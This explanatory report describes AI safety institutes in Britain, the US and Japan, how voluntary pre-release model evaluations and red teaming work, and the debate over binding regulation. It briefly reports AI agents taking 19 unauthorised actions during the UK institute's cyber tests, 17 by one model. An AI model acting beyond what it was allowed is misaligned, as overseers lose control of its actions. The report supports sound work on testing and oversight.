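# Voluntary AI Safety Testing by AI Safety Institutes and the Case for Binding Regulation

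## What AI safety institutes are, and what makes a measure voluntary or binding

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI models and develops safety guidance. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan opened its own in February 2024, and several other governments have followed. The institutes employ machine-learning researchers, engineers, and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory powers. They can ask a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a model and report what they find, but they cannot compel the company to take part or stop a release.

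People disagree about whether voluntary testing is enough. Supporters argue that it gives government experts quick access to new models, and that the tests can change as fast as the models do. Critics reply that a company can withdraw just when testing matters most, and they want binding law. A middle position is to keep the tests and standards developed under the voluntary system but make them legal duties.

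### Where the institutes came from

The UK and US institutes date from the same week. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warned that frontier models could cause serious harm and said their developers had a particular responsibility for safety testing, but it placed no legal duty on anyone. At the summit a smaller group of governments and companies also agreed that governments should help test models before and after release, so governments needed people who could do the testing.

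Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million in 2023, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit later that year. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute in a speech in London on the summit's opening day. The Commerce Department housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry and does not regulate. The department named the institute's first director in early 2024.

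Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a body under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. It focuses more on guidance than the other two institutes do. In its first year it published one guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The institutes probably lack legal power partly because they were set up quickly. A government can create a technical unit inside an existing department within months, but it needs a statute to create a regulator that can fine a company or block a product. In 2023, none of the three countries had such a statute for frontier models.

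| | UK institute | US institute | Japanese institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Commerce Department, through NIST | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023, running from early 2024 | February 2024 |
| Budget and staff | Roughly $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | $10 million a year; a small staff with recent departures | Funding through its host agency; a few dozen staff in 2025 |
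| Present name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Japan AI Safety Institute |
| Mandate | Test frontier models and research their risks, with a stress on security and crime | Evaluate models for national security risks; develop guidelines; assess foreign models | Develop evaluation methods and guidance; coordinate across ministries |

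Most of the leading frontier developers are American, but the American institute's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. The table's rough UK figure is based on that ratio. According to the same report, the Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. The institute also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

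Its place in government is shifting too. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. According to that report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had about six months earlier invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the institute. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they are consistent. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the institute's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

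### Three names in three years

The British and American governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud, and would not work on freedom of speech. It kept its host department and staff and still issues guidance. Its technical guidance of October 2026 covers gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

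On 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he called the new center "pro-innovation, pro-science," complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. The trade outlet FedScoop judged the institute's main role to be "more or less the same" after the change. NIST confirmed in its June 2025 announcements that CAISI would stay within NIST as industry's main government contact for testing.

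The third name is harder to date. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), the order directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" on websites, in reports and other non-statutory material. A day after the signing, NIST's topic page on AI, which goes back to 2017, carried the title *Super intelligence*. Reuters was calling the institute CAISSI by 12 October. So the renaming probably happened in the two weeks after the order, with the order as its legal basis. But the order is only a general instruction about vocabulary, and simply swapping the terms would not have produced the new name, which also puts "innovation" ahead of "standards".

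CAISSI deals with the same systems as CAISI did, although its new name can mislead. According to Wiley, "SI" in the order includes the existing statutory definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and the order leaves statutes unchanged. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) noted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The mandate has hardly changed either: NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence repeats the 2025 wording about serving as industry's primary point of contact, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

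That page is the clearest statement of what the US institute is for. The institute is meant to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to help industry develop voluntary standards and to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in the systems of adversary countries. Finally, it is meant to represent American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The institute's official duties therefore include opposing some kinds of regulation, which is relevant when American officials cite its testing as evidence that regulation is unnecessary.

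Neither renaming required an act of Congress. Lutnick announced the 2025 change as a reform within his own department, and the 2026 change seems to follow from a presidential order. A body without a basis in statute can lose its name, leader or tasks in the same way. Some legislators want to make the centre more durable. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Writing the centre into law would protect it but would not by itself require any company to submit a model.

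### The international network

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten governments and the European Union agreed to connect their institutes and similar bodies. The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes met for the first time in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

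The network is a forum for comparing methods. Members run joint testing exercises and try to agree on how to measure a model's abilities, so that researchers in Tokyo can interpret a result from London. NIST's list of AI news includes the network's publication of key practices and open questions for measurement, as well as joint work by the UK and US institutes. None of this binds the members or the companies, but it could still matter to binding law, because a legislature that wants to require tests needs tests that experts in more than one country accept.

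### Four questions that separate voluntary from binding

A measure can be strict in one respect and loose in another, although much of the argument treats "voluntary" and "binding" as two separate categories. It helps to ask whether a company must take part, who writes the standard, who checks whether the company meets it, and what happens after a breach.

The answers for five common instruments run roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

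| Instrument | Must a company take part? | Who writes the standard? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical guide | No | An institute or standards body, often after public comment | Nobody, unless the company arranges it | Nothing |
| Public pledge | No | The companies, often with a government | The company itself, plus outsiders working from public information | Criticism, but no legal penalty specific to the pledge |
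| Evaluation agreement | No | The institute and the company, by negotiation | The institute | Usually the end of the arrangement |
| Code backed by law | Yes, as to the legal duties behind the code | Experts and industry write the detail; the legislature sets the duty | A regulator | A fine or an order |
| Licence | Yes, before release | The legislature and a regulator | A regulator | Refusal or loss of permission, and penalties |

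A technical guide is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule, but it can still influence what developers do. The US institute is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. If the final version is good, developers may adopt it because it saves them work or because customers ask for it.

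A public pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a promise made in the company's name that others can compare with its conduct. Leading AI companies made such promises to the Biden administration, and they signed a new safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Many companies have gone further and published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model abilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company usually writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can revise the text.

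Under an evaluation agreement, a company gives an institute access to its models on negotiated terms, though no law requires it to. The US institute signed its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Many of these evaluations are pre-deployment evaluations, which look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before a model is released. The agreement may contain legally enforceable terms, for instance on confidentiality, but the company chooses whether to sign it, and the institute cannot block a release because of a bad test result.

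A company cannot simply ignore a code that is backed by law. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with input from industry and others. Signing is optional, and Meta declined. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties in the EU's AI Act and show by some other means that it does. This is a form of co-regulation, in which industry or technical bodies write the detailed standards and the law makes them enforceable.

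Under a licensing system, a company may not release a product until an authority approves it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. Binding rules can also work without advance approval, as they do for car safety in the United States. The federal regulator sets standards and crashes cars to gather data, while manufacturers certify their own models. The regulator can order a recall.

No single ranking of the five instruments holds for every question. An evaluation agreement can provide better checking than a binding code, because government experts who spend weeks attacking a model may learn more than a regulator who reads the company's paperwork. The agreement is weak on whether a company must take part and what happens after a breach. Those two questions decide whether a measure is binding, which here means a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce with a penalty or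 an order.

That definition also helps place less clear cases. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a law that calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, but it carries no penalties, so it is close to voluntary. Government purchasing can bring testing closer to binding. The US institute has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI. No company has to sell to the government, but one that wants to may find the test hard to avoid. An institute has little need for a company's consent to test open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. The US institute evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An institute needs an agreement mainly for models that a company keeps on its own servers, especially before release.

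Accountability is relevant to what happens after a breach. An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

### Timeline

- **1–2 November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park; the UK and the US announce their institutes.
- **14 February 2024:** Japan opens its institute.
- **21–22 May 2024:** At the Seoul summit governments agree to link their institutes, and sixteen companies sign safety commitments.
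- **1 August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force, with its duties phased in over the following years.
- **14 February 2025:** The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **3 June 2025:** The US institute becomes CAISI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump issues *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that tells agencies to develop evaluation frameworks for advanced AI.
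- **29 September 2026:** Trump orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence"; technology companies sign a separate accord, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported.
- **12 October 2026:** The name CAISSI is in use by this date, amid reports that senior staff will move to the White House.
- **6 December 2026:** Some federal agencies still write "AI", Giella reports.

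## How a voluntary evaluation works, from access to report

The US institute has the largest publicly announced group of evaluation agreements. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined OpenAI and Anthropic to make five companies. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) counted every major American frontier developer as a participant. That is close to right, but Meta, which also builds large models, was not one of the five.

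### What the company and the institute agree

Under the May agreements, the institute can evaluate models before and after release and do research with the developers. NIST also expects the agreements to encourage voluntary product improvements and help the government understand the state of international competition in AI. The announcement does not include a minimum length for a test, a deadline for a company to respond to the findings or a rule on what the institute may publish.

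The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are older. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, described two memoranda that would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that the institute has since renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The main focus of the announcements shifted from safety risks and how to reduce them in 2024 to national security in 2026.

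The British government has published some of its memoranda. One is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) from DSIT, the UK institute's host department. Under it, Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models and share information on signs of accelerating AI progress and on emerging security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months and is not legally binding. It does not define "priority" or specify how long before a release the access should begin.

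DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is looser still. It lists what the collaboration "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information, and contains no promise of access before release. Both memoranda also cover matters far from testing, including AI in public services. The government therefore wants other help from the companies it is asking for model access, which could make it reluctant to press them.

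### Getting access to the model

Most people use a frontier model through a product that refuses some requests, filters others and may ban a user who keeps trying. A tester with only that product would see many refusals and learn little about what the model can do, so the institutes ask for more access than customers get. In October 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) described the access it needed in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It wanted both the version meant for release and a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. It also wanted to be able to switch safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

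Testers use the unprotected version to measure what a user could do if the safeguards failed or someone removed them, and the protected version to measure how much skill and effort it takes to get past the safeguards. If they tested only the finished product, they could confuse a model that is very capable in biology and well protected with one that is much less capable and barely protected.

The May 2026 announcement confirms that developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave the UK institute helpful-only models, prototypes of unreleased safeguards and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. *Strengthening our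 safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could also see how close an attack had come to succeeding from the scores of Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for harmful content.

This kind of access makes testing faster, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. A government expert who knows how a safeguard works and cannot be banned has advantages that a criminal lacks. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures the UK institute found would be much harder for an ordinary attacker to reach. A successful attack under these conditions shows that a weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence about how soon an outsider would find it.

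Evaluators may also need classified knowledge of weapons, which only governments hold, to judge whether a model's answer would really help someone build one. The May agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the US government may take part. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that the US institute convenes.

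The institutes and the companies also keep some things from each other. The UK institute gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and restricts information to staff who need it. It has argued that testers need safeguards, such as a guarantee that the company will not log their prompts. A company that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or block those attacks and leave similar ones open. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute would keep the details of its methods confidential for this reason.

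### Deciding what to test for

The institute chooses which risks to test for, within the limits of its mandate and the agreement. In 2024 the UK institute worked on four areas: misuse, the effects of AI on people and society, systems that act with little human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. Its misuse work focused on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. The US institute's current mandate is narrower and stresses demonstrable national security risks, so its tests could leave out, for example, how easily a model manipulates lonely users.

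A broad worry such as "biological misuse" is too vague to test, so AISI starts with a risk model, which describes how something a model can do could lead to harm in the world. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the test prompts should sound like a beginner's, and the institute may take them from recordings of real beginners using a model. Often the harmful act is too dangerous to try. Testers then use a safer task that needs similar skills, and they have to show that success on it is evidence about the harmful act.

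The UK institute does most of this work before it receives the model. Staff write down the tasks, the scoring rules and the comparisons they will make, and they outline the report, including the kinds of headline claim to expect. The institute likens this to preregistration, the practice in medicine and psychology of fixing a study's methods before collecting data. Planning in advance makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards, and it saves time when a release is close.

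### The tests

The institutes use four main kinds of test. The joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024 illustrates the cheaper kinds well, because both institutes published numbers in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

Question sets measure knowledge and problem-solving. The US institute gave o1 multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, and it did about as well as the best earlier models in the comparison. Its score rose when the testers connected it to bioinformatics software. Another AI model usually marks answers to open-ended questions using a scheme written by experts, and people check its marking. Question sets are quick to run and cover many topics, but someone who answers questions well may still fail in a laboratory. The UK institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

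In agent tasks, the model receives software tools and must complete a task that takes many steps. The cyber tasks are often "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. The US institute used 40 public challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%, a difference of four challenges. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On the "apprentice"-level challenges, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%.

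O1 came out ahead in one country's tests and behind in the other's. The institutes had chosen different tasks, and they cautioned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. O1 also had trouble using tools, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from mistakes. They noted that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. An evaluation score depends partly on the model and partly on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the best out of it, so a dangerous model can look harmless if that effort is weak.

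In expert red teaming, a specialist may try to get the model's help with each step of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal and see how far the model can take it. Experts also test safeguards by looking for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the protections on many different harmful requests. Red teaming gives a much fuller picture than a score does, but it takes a lot of skilled labour, so it covers fewer subjects, and the UK institute usually tried each scenario only once.

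Human uplift trials come closest to measuring the danger that worries governments. Researchers give some participants an AI model and others only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how well they do on a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. These trials are slow and need careful design, but their results can help testers decide what score on a quicker test should cause concern.

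The UK institute runs its tests on Inspect, an open-source framework it built for itself and other researchers. A test in Inspect has a set of questions or challenges, instructions for how the model should work through them, and a method of scoring the answers. Testers can swap in another company's model and leave the rest unchanged, which makes comparisons fairer. In November 2024 AISI announced the release of dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. Outsiders can run these, but they cannot repeat the institute's private tests or use the models without safeguards that companies let it test.

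How many of these methods a model goes through depends on the time available. The UK institute's 2024 plan had three levels:

| Level | What it involves | When the institute uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | To spot possible concerns quickly | A few days of testing; one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Hand-made elicitation, new attacks and some expert red teaming | When automated tests suggest a relevant jump in ability | One to two weeks of testing |
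| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, and possibly human uplift trials | After a large jump or worrying earlier results | Several weeks of testing |

AISI called this an ideal it was still working towards. The danger is that the automated tests miss an ability, so nobody starts the slower tests that would have found it. The institute was also considering doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one due for release. That would give it more time, but the results might not hold for the final version.

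### From findings to a public report

The company receives an evaluation's findings before the public does. The two institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before it released the model on 5 December 2024, but they did not publish their report until 18 December, when the public had been able to use the model for almost two weeks.

Testing safeguards involves more back-and-forth between the institute and the company. Between May and August 2025, the UK institute attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during the most important periods. Both companies say this work led to fixes. OpenAI concluded that a continuing collaboration can produce more than a single test before a launch.

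Published reports tend to be cautious and incomplete. The o1 testers called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources, and they made no claims about other versions of the model. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology results. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. The reports also do not certify models as safe, because AISI considered the science too young for that.

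### Which steps the company controls

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Whether to take part | The company |
| When access begins | The company, within whatever it has agreed |
| Which versions and documents testers receive | The company, after negotiation |
| Risks and methods | The institute |
| How long testing lasts before release | The company, because it sets the release date |
| What to do about the findings | The company |
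| What the public learns | The government for its own report; the company for its own account |

In a voluntary evaluation, the company controls access to the model. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute a chance to test it first. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

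It is unclear why Anthropic did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release. Only selected American organisations could use the model, but the same kind of restriction had applied to its predecessor, Mythos 5, which the institute did test. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted another possible factor. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had then paused some external cyber evaluations. Neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed a link. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

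Companies also control evaluations, less visibly, through timing. A company that grants access ten days before a launch effectively rules out the UK institute's most thorough tests, even if it cooperates fully during those ten days. The institute can ask for more time, and the June 2026 US executive order provides for a 30-day access window, but the company still decides when to launch.

The government itself can stop publication. In June 2026 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the US institute to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order. In a letter his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the institute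 publish again. He argued that public findings help other researchers and that the institute had used them to warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The institute had not resumed publishing by early November.

Budd's letter also describes a separate testing process under the June order. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to run classified assessments of what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company could therefore submit a model and not see the full results, which would make it hard to fix any problems the assessment found.

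### The written guidance

An institute can examine only a few models closely. The US and Japanese governments publish guidance for other developers and for the work that companies do before government testing. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this guidance work in both countries as a light-touch development of standard procedures and contrasts it with similar work in the European Union, which feeds into regulation.

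The best-known document is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which predates the US institute. NIST wrote it on instructions from Congress for any organisation that builds or uses AI, whether a bank or a frontier developer. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" means giving named people responsibility for AI risks and setting policies for them to follow. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how it could go wrong. "Measure" means assessing those risks with suitable tests, and "manage" means deciding which to reduce, accept or avoid.

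The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two companies could follow it conscientiously and make opposite decisions about releasing the same model. It is still useful as a common vocabulary. Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, told SecureWorld that government reviews of new models should rest on consistent frameworks like this one and not become a "checkbox exercise".

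NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk, known as AI 800-1, is much closer to what the institutes do. The US institute issued it in July 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It covers powerful general-purpose models that someone might misuse, for example to make weapons or attack computer networks. Under the guidance, developers should estimate what such a model will be able to do before they build it, consider who might misuse it and plan how to keep the risk acceptable. They should also protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards.

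The draft then asks the developer to measure the risk of misuse and to release the model only once that risk is under control. After release, it asks the developer to monitor for misuse, respond to what it finds and tell the public how it manages the risk. An institute's evaluation follows roughly the same sequence, but here the developer sets the threshold and assesses its own work unless it brings in an outside evaluator.

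Japan's institute published its two guides in September 2024. The evaluation guide is mainly for companies that develop or provide systems based on large language models, and it lists ten things to examine. Several, such as security, high-risk uses and resistance to misinformation, would be familiar to the British and American testers. Others, such as fairness, privacy, explainability and data quality, are closer to ordinary product quality and consumer protection. The guide suggests questions to ask under each heading and recommends repeating the evaluation as the system changes. It would help a firm putting a chatbot on its website, whereas most of AI 800-1 would be of little use to that firm.

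The guide to red teaming sets out fifteen steps, from forming a team to following up on repairs. The team should include people who understand the business where the system will operate as well as security specialists, because an answer that is harmless in a shopping assistant could be dangerous in a hospital. The team plans attacks based on how the system is built, including any databases and filters connected to the model, and carries them out before release and again later as needed. It then reports the weaknesses to the company's managers, who decide which ones to fix.

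## The case for voluntary standards and testing

Most supporters of voluntary testing accept that AI companies should be subject to some laws, and privacy, copyright and consumer protection law already apply to them. The dispute is about whether a government should add duties aimed at frontier models, such as submitting each one for testing before release. The national governments of Britain, Japan and the United States have so far chosen not to, and their reasons rest on five premises.

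Some of these premises support voluntary measures only for now, while others would support them permanently. The two positions are easy to confuse because both recommend the same policy today.

### The science of testing is young

A law that requires a safety test has to specify what counts as passing, and the testers do not yet agree on that. OpenAI's o1 came out ahead of other models in the American institute's cyber challenges but behind in the British institute's, so its result on a legally required test would have depended on which set of challenges the legislature chose.

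The British government made this argument in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a public consultation. Ministers argued that if they acted before they understood the risks and remedies, the country would lose some of the benefits of AI and find it harder to adapt to new dangers. But they also wrote that the challenges of AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured".

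Critics answer that a law can require developers to disclose what they know about a model's risks, report serious incidents and admit outside testers without prescribing a test, and that the evidence would help the science mature. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) observed that many frontier rules concentrate on evaluation, transparency and reporting because the field is so new. Waiting is also risky if models improve faster than the tests do. In late November 2026 the UK institute warned the prime minister, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read the passage to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

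Supporters can reply that even a reporting duty requires someone to define which models it covers and what counts as an incident, and that a bad definition could overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports. That is a much stronger reason to draft a modest law carefully than to have no law.

### Guidance is quicker to change than law

NIST published its draft guidance on misuse in July 2024 and revised it six months later, which is faster than legislatures usually move. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper cited the Online Safety Act as a warning. He argued that Parliament should not still be discussing AI legislation in seven years' time, when the world would have moved on. Harper did want a law, but a short one requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles.

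The European Union's AI Act shows how a rule can become outdated. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. This was reasonable because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. But by January 2025, as Caputo pointed out, developers were also getting large gains from "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it answers a question. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. Caputo thought the Act's references to "models" were becoming outdated too, as more of the risk came from agents and larger systems built around models.

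Legislators can plan for this. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, called the EU law "adaptive legislation" because its drafters left many details vague so that officials could settle them later. The European Commission can also decide that a particular model poses systemic risk, and it must keep the criteria current. Caputo gave these provisions some credit but expected the fixed number to matter more in practice, because it gives an office with few staff a clear cut-off.

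Britain has a faster way to change the law. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, suggested in the June debate that the government could regulate on the institute's advice, if necessary through "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers amend Acts of Parliament by regulation. Parliament gets much less chance to examine these changes, so a law can be quick to change if legislators accept weaker scrutiny. The flexibility of voluntary arrangements has a similar drawback, because a government can drop them as easily as it revises them. Tarassenko warned that a future British government could repurpose or close the institute overnight.

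### Companies share more with a partner than with an enforcer

One argument for voluntary testing is that an institute learns more from companies because it cannot punish them. A company that reveals a weakness in its model to a regulator may be providing evidence for a fine, while an institute that works as a partner helps the company fix the weakness.

British ministers point to their institute's access to AI models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records evidence that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave to an inquiry in February 2026. He called the institute "unparalleled globally" in its access to models before release and saw no reason to redesign it. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the June debate, told peers that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened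 their safeguards because of its findings. According to Tarassenko, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, took this as proof that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first.

The obvious objection to voluntary testing is that a company can stop sharing its models. Seven months after Narayan's evidence, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, warned in June that a "more blindly profit-driven company" might not show the restraint that Anthropic showed with its earlier model. In November the MP Liam Byrne complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

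Supporters of voluntary testing can still argue that a law could compel companies to provide their models but would make them less cooperative in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute early prototypes, internal policies and frequent meetings, which a legislature would find hard to list in advance. Under a legal requirement, a company might follow its lawyers' advice and hand over only what the law demanded. This is plausible but untested, because Britain has never compelled access to a frontier model. The institute's success may also owe more to its budget and skilled staff than to its lack of legal power. Even if compulsion would reduce cooperation, a government could leave testing to the institute and give enforcement to another body.

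### Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms

If a safety assessment costs roughly the same for every developer, it takes a much larger share of a start-up's money than of Google's. Young told the Lords that more red tape would favour "well-resourced incumbents who can afford compliance departments". A compulsory review also delays useful medical or coding tools along with dangerous ones. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that began the present British policy, gave undue burdens on business as a reason not to legislate early.

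The premise is much stronger against a law covering every use of AI than against one covering only frontier models. Very few companies build frontier models, and most of them are rich. In its 2024 response, the British government considered binding requirements for only a "small number of organisations". The start-up news site Sifted reported the day the response appeared that smaller companies seemed reassured (*AI startups stay cool as UK signals 'binding' safety requirements*, 2024).

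That narrow targeting may not last. As Caputo explained, regulators can concentrate on a few large companies because frontier models have needed enormous training runs, which only those companies can afford. If developers find cheaper ways to reach the same abilities, more firms, including smaller ones, will build frontier models. Lawmakers would then have to either leave the smaller firms unregulated or burden them with compliance.

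The absence of a law can also harm businesses. In 2023 DSIT reported industry complaints that the lack of cross-cutting rules created uncertainty and undermined business confidence. A speaker in a Lords debate of January 2026, also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, made a similar complaint, saying that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux". How much binding rules slow innovation is an empirical question, but failing to pass a promised law also creates problems for companies.

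### A country that regulates alone loses ground

Lord Markham, another Conservative, described AI in the June debate as "a winner-takes-all world". He argued that Britain would only be restricting itself unless every country and every terrorist group accepted the same rules. Young thought heavy regulation would make Britain lose its place as third in the world in AI. The White House is also wary of any measure that could make American firms lose ground to Asian rivals, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

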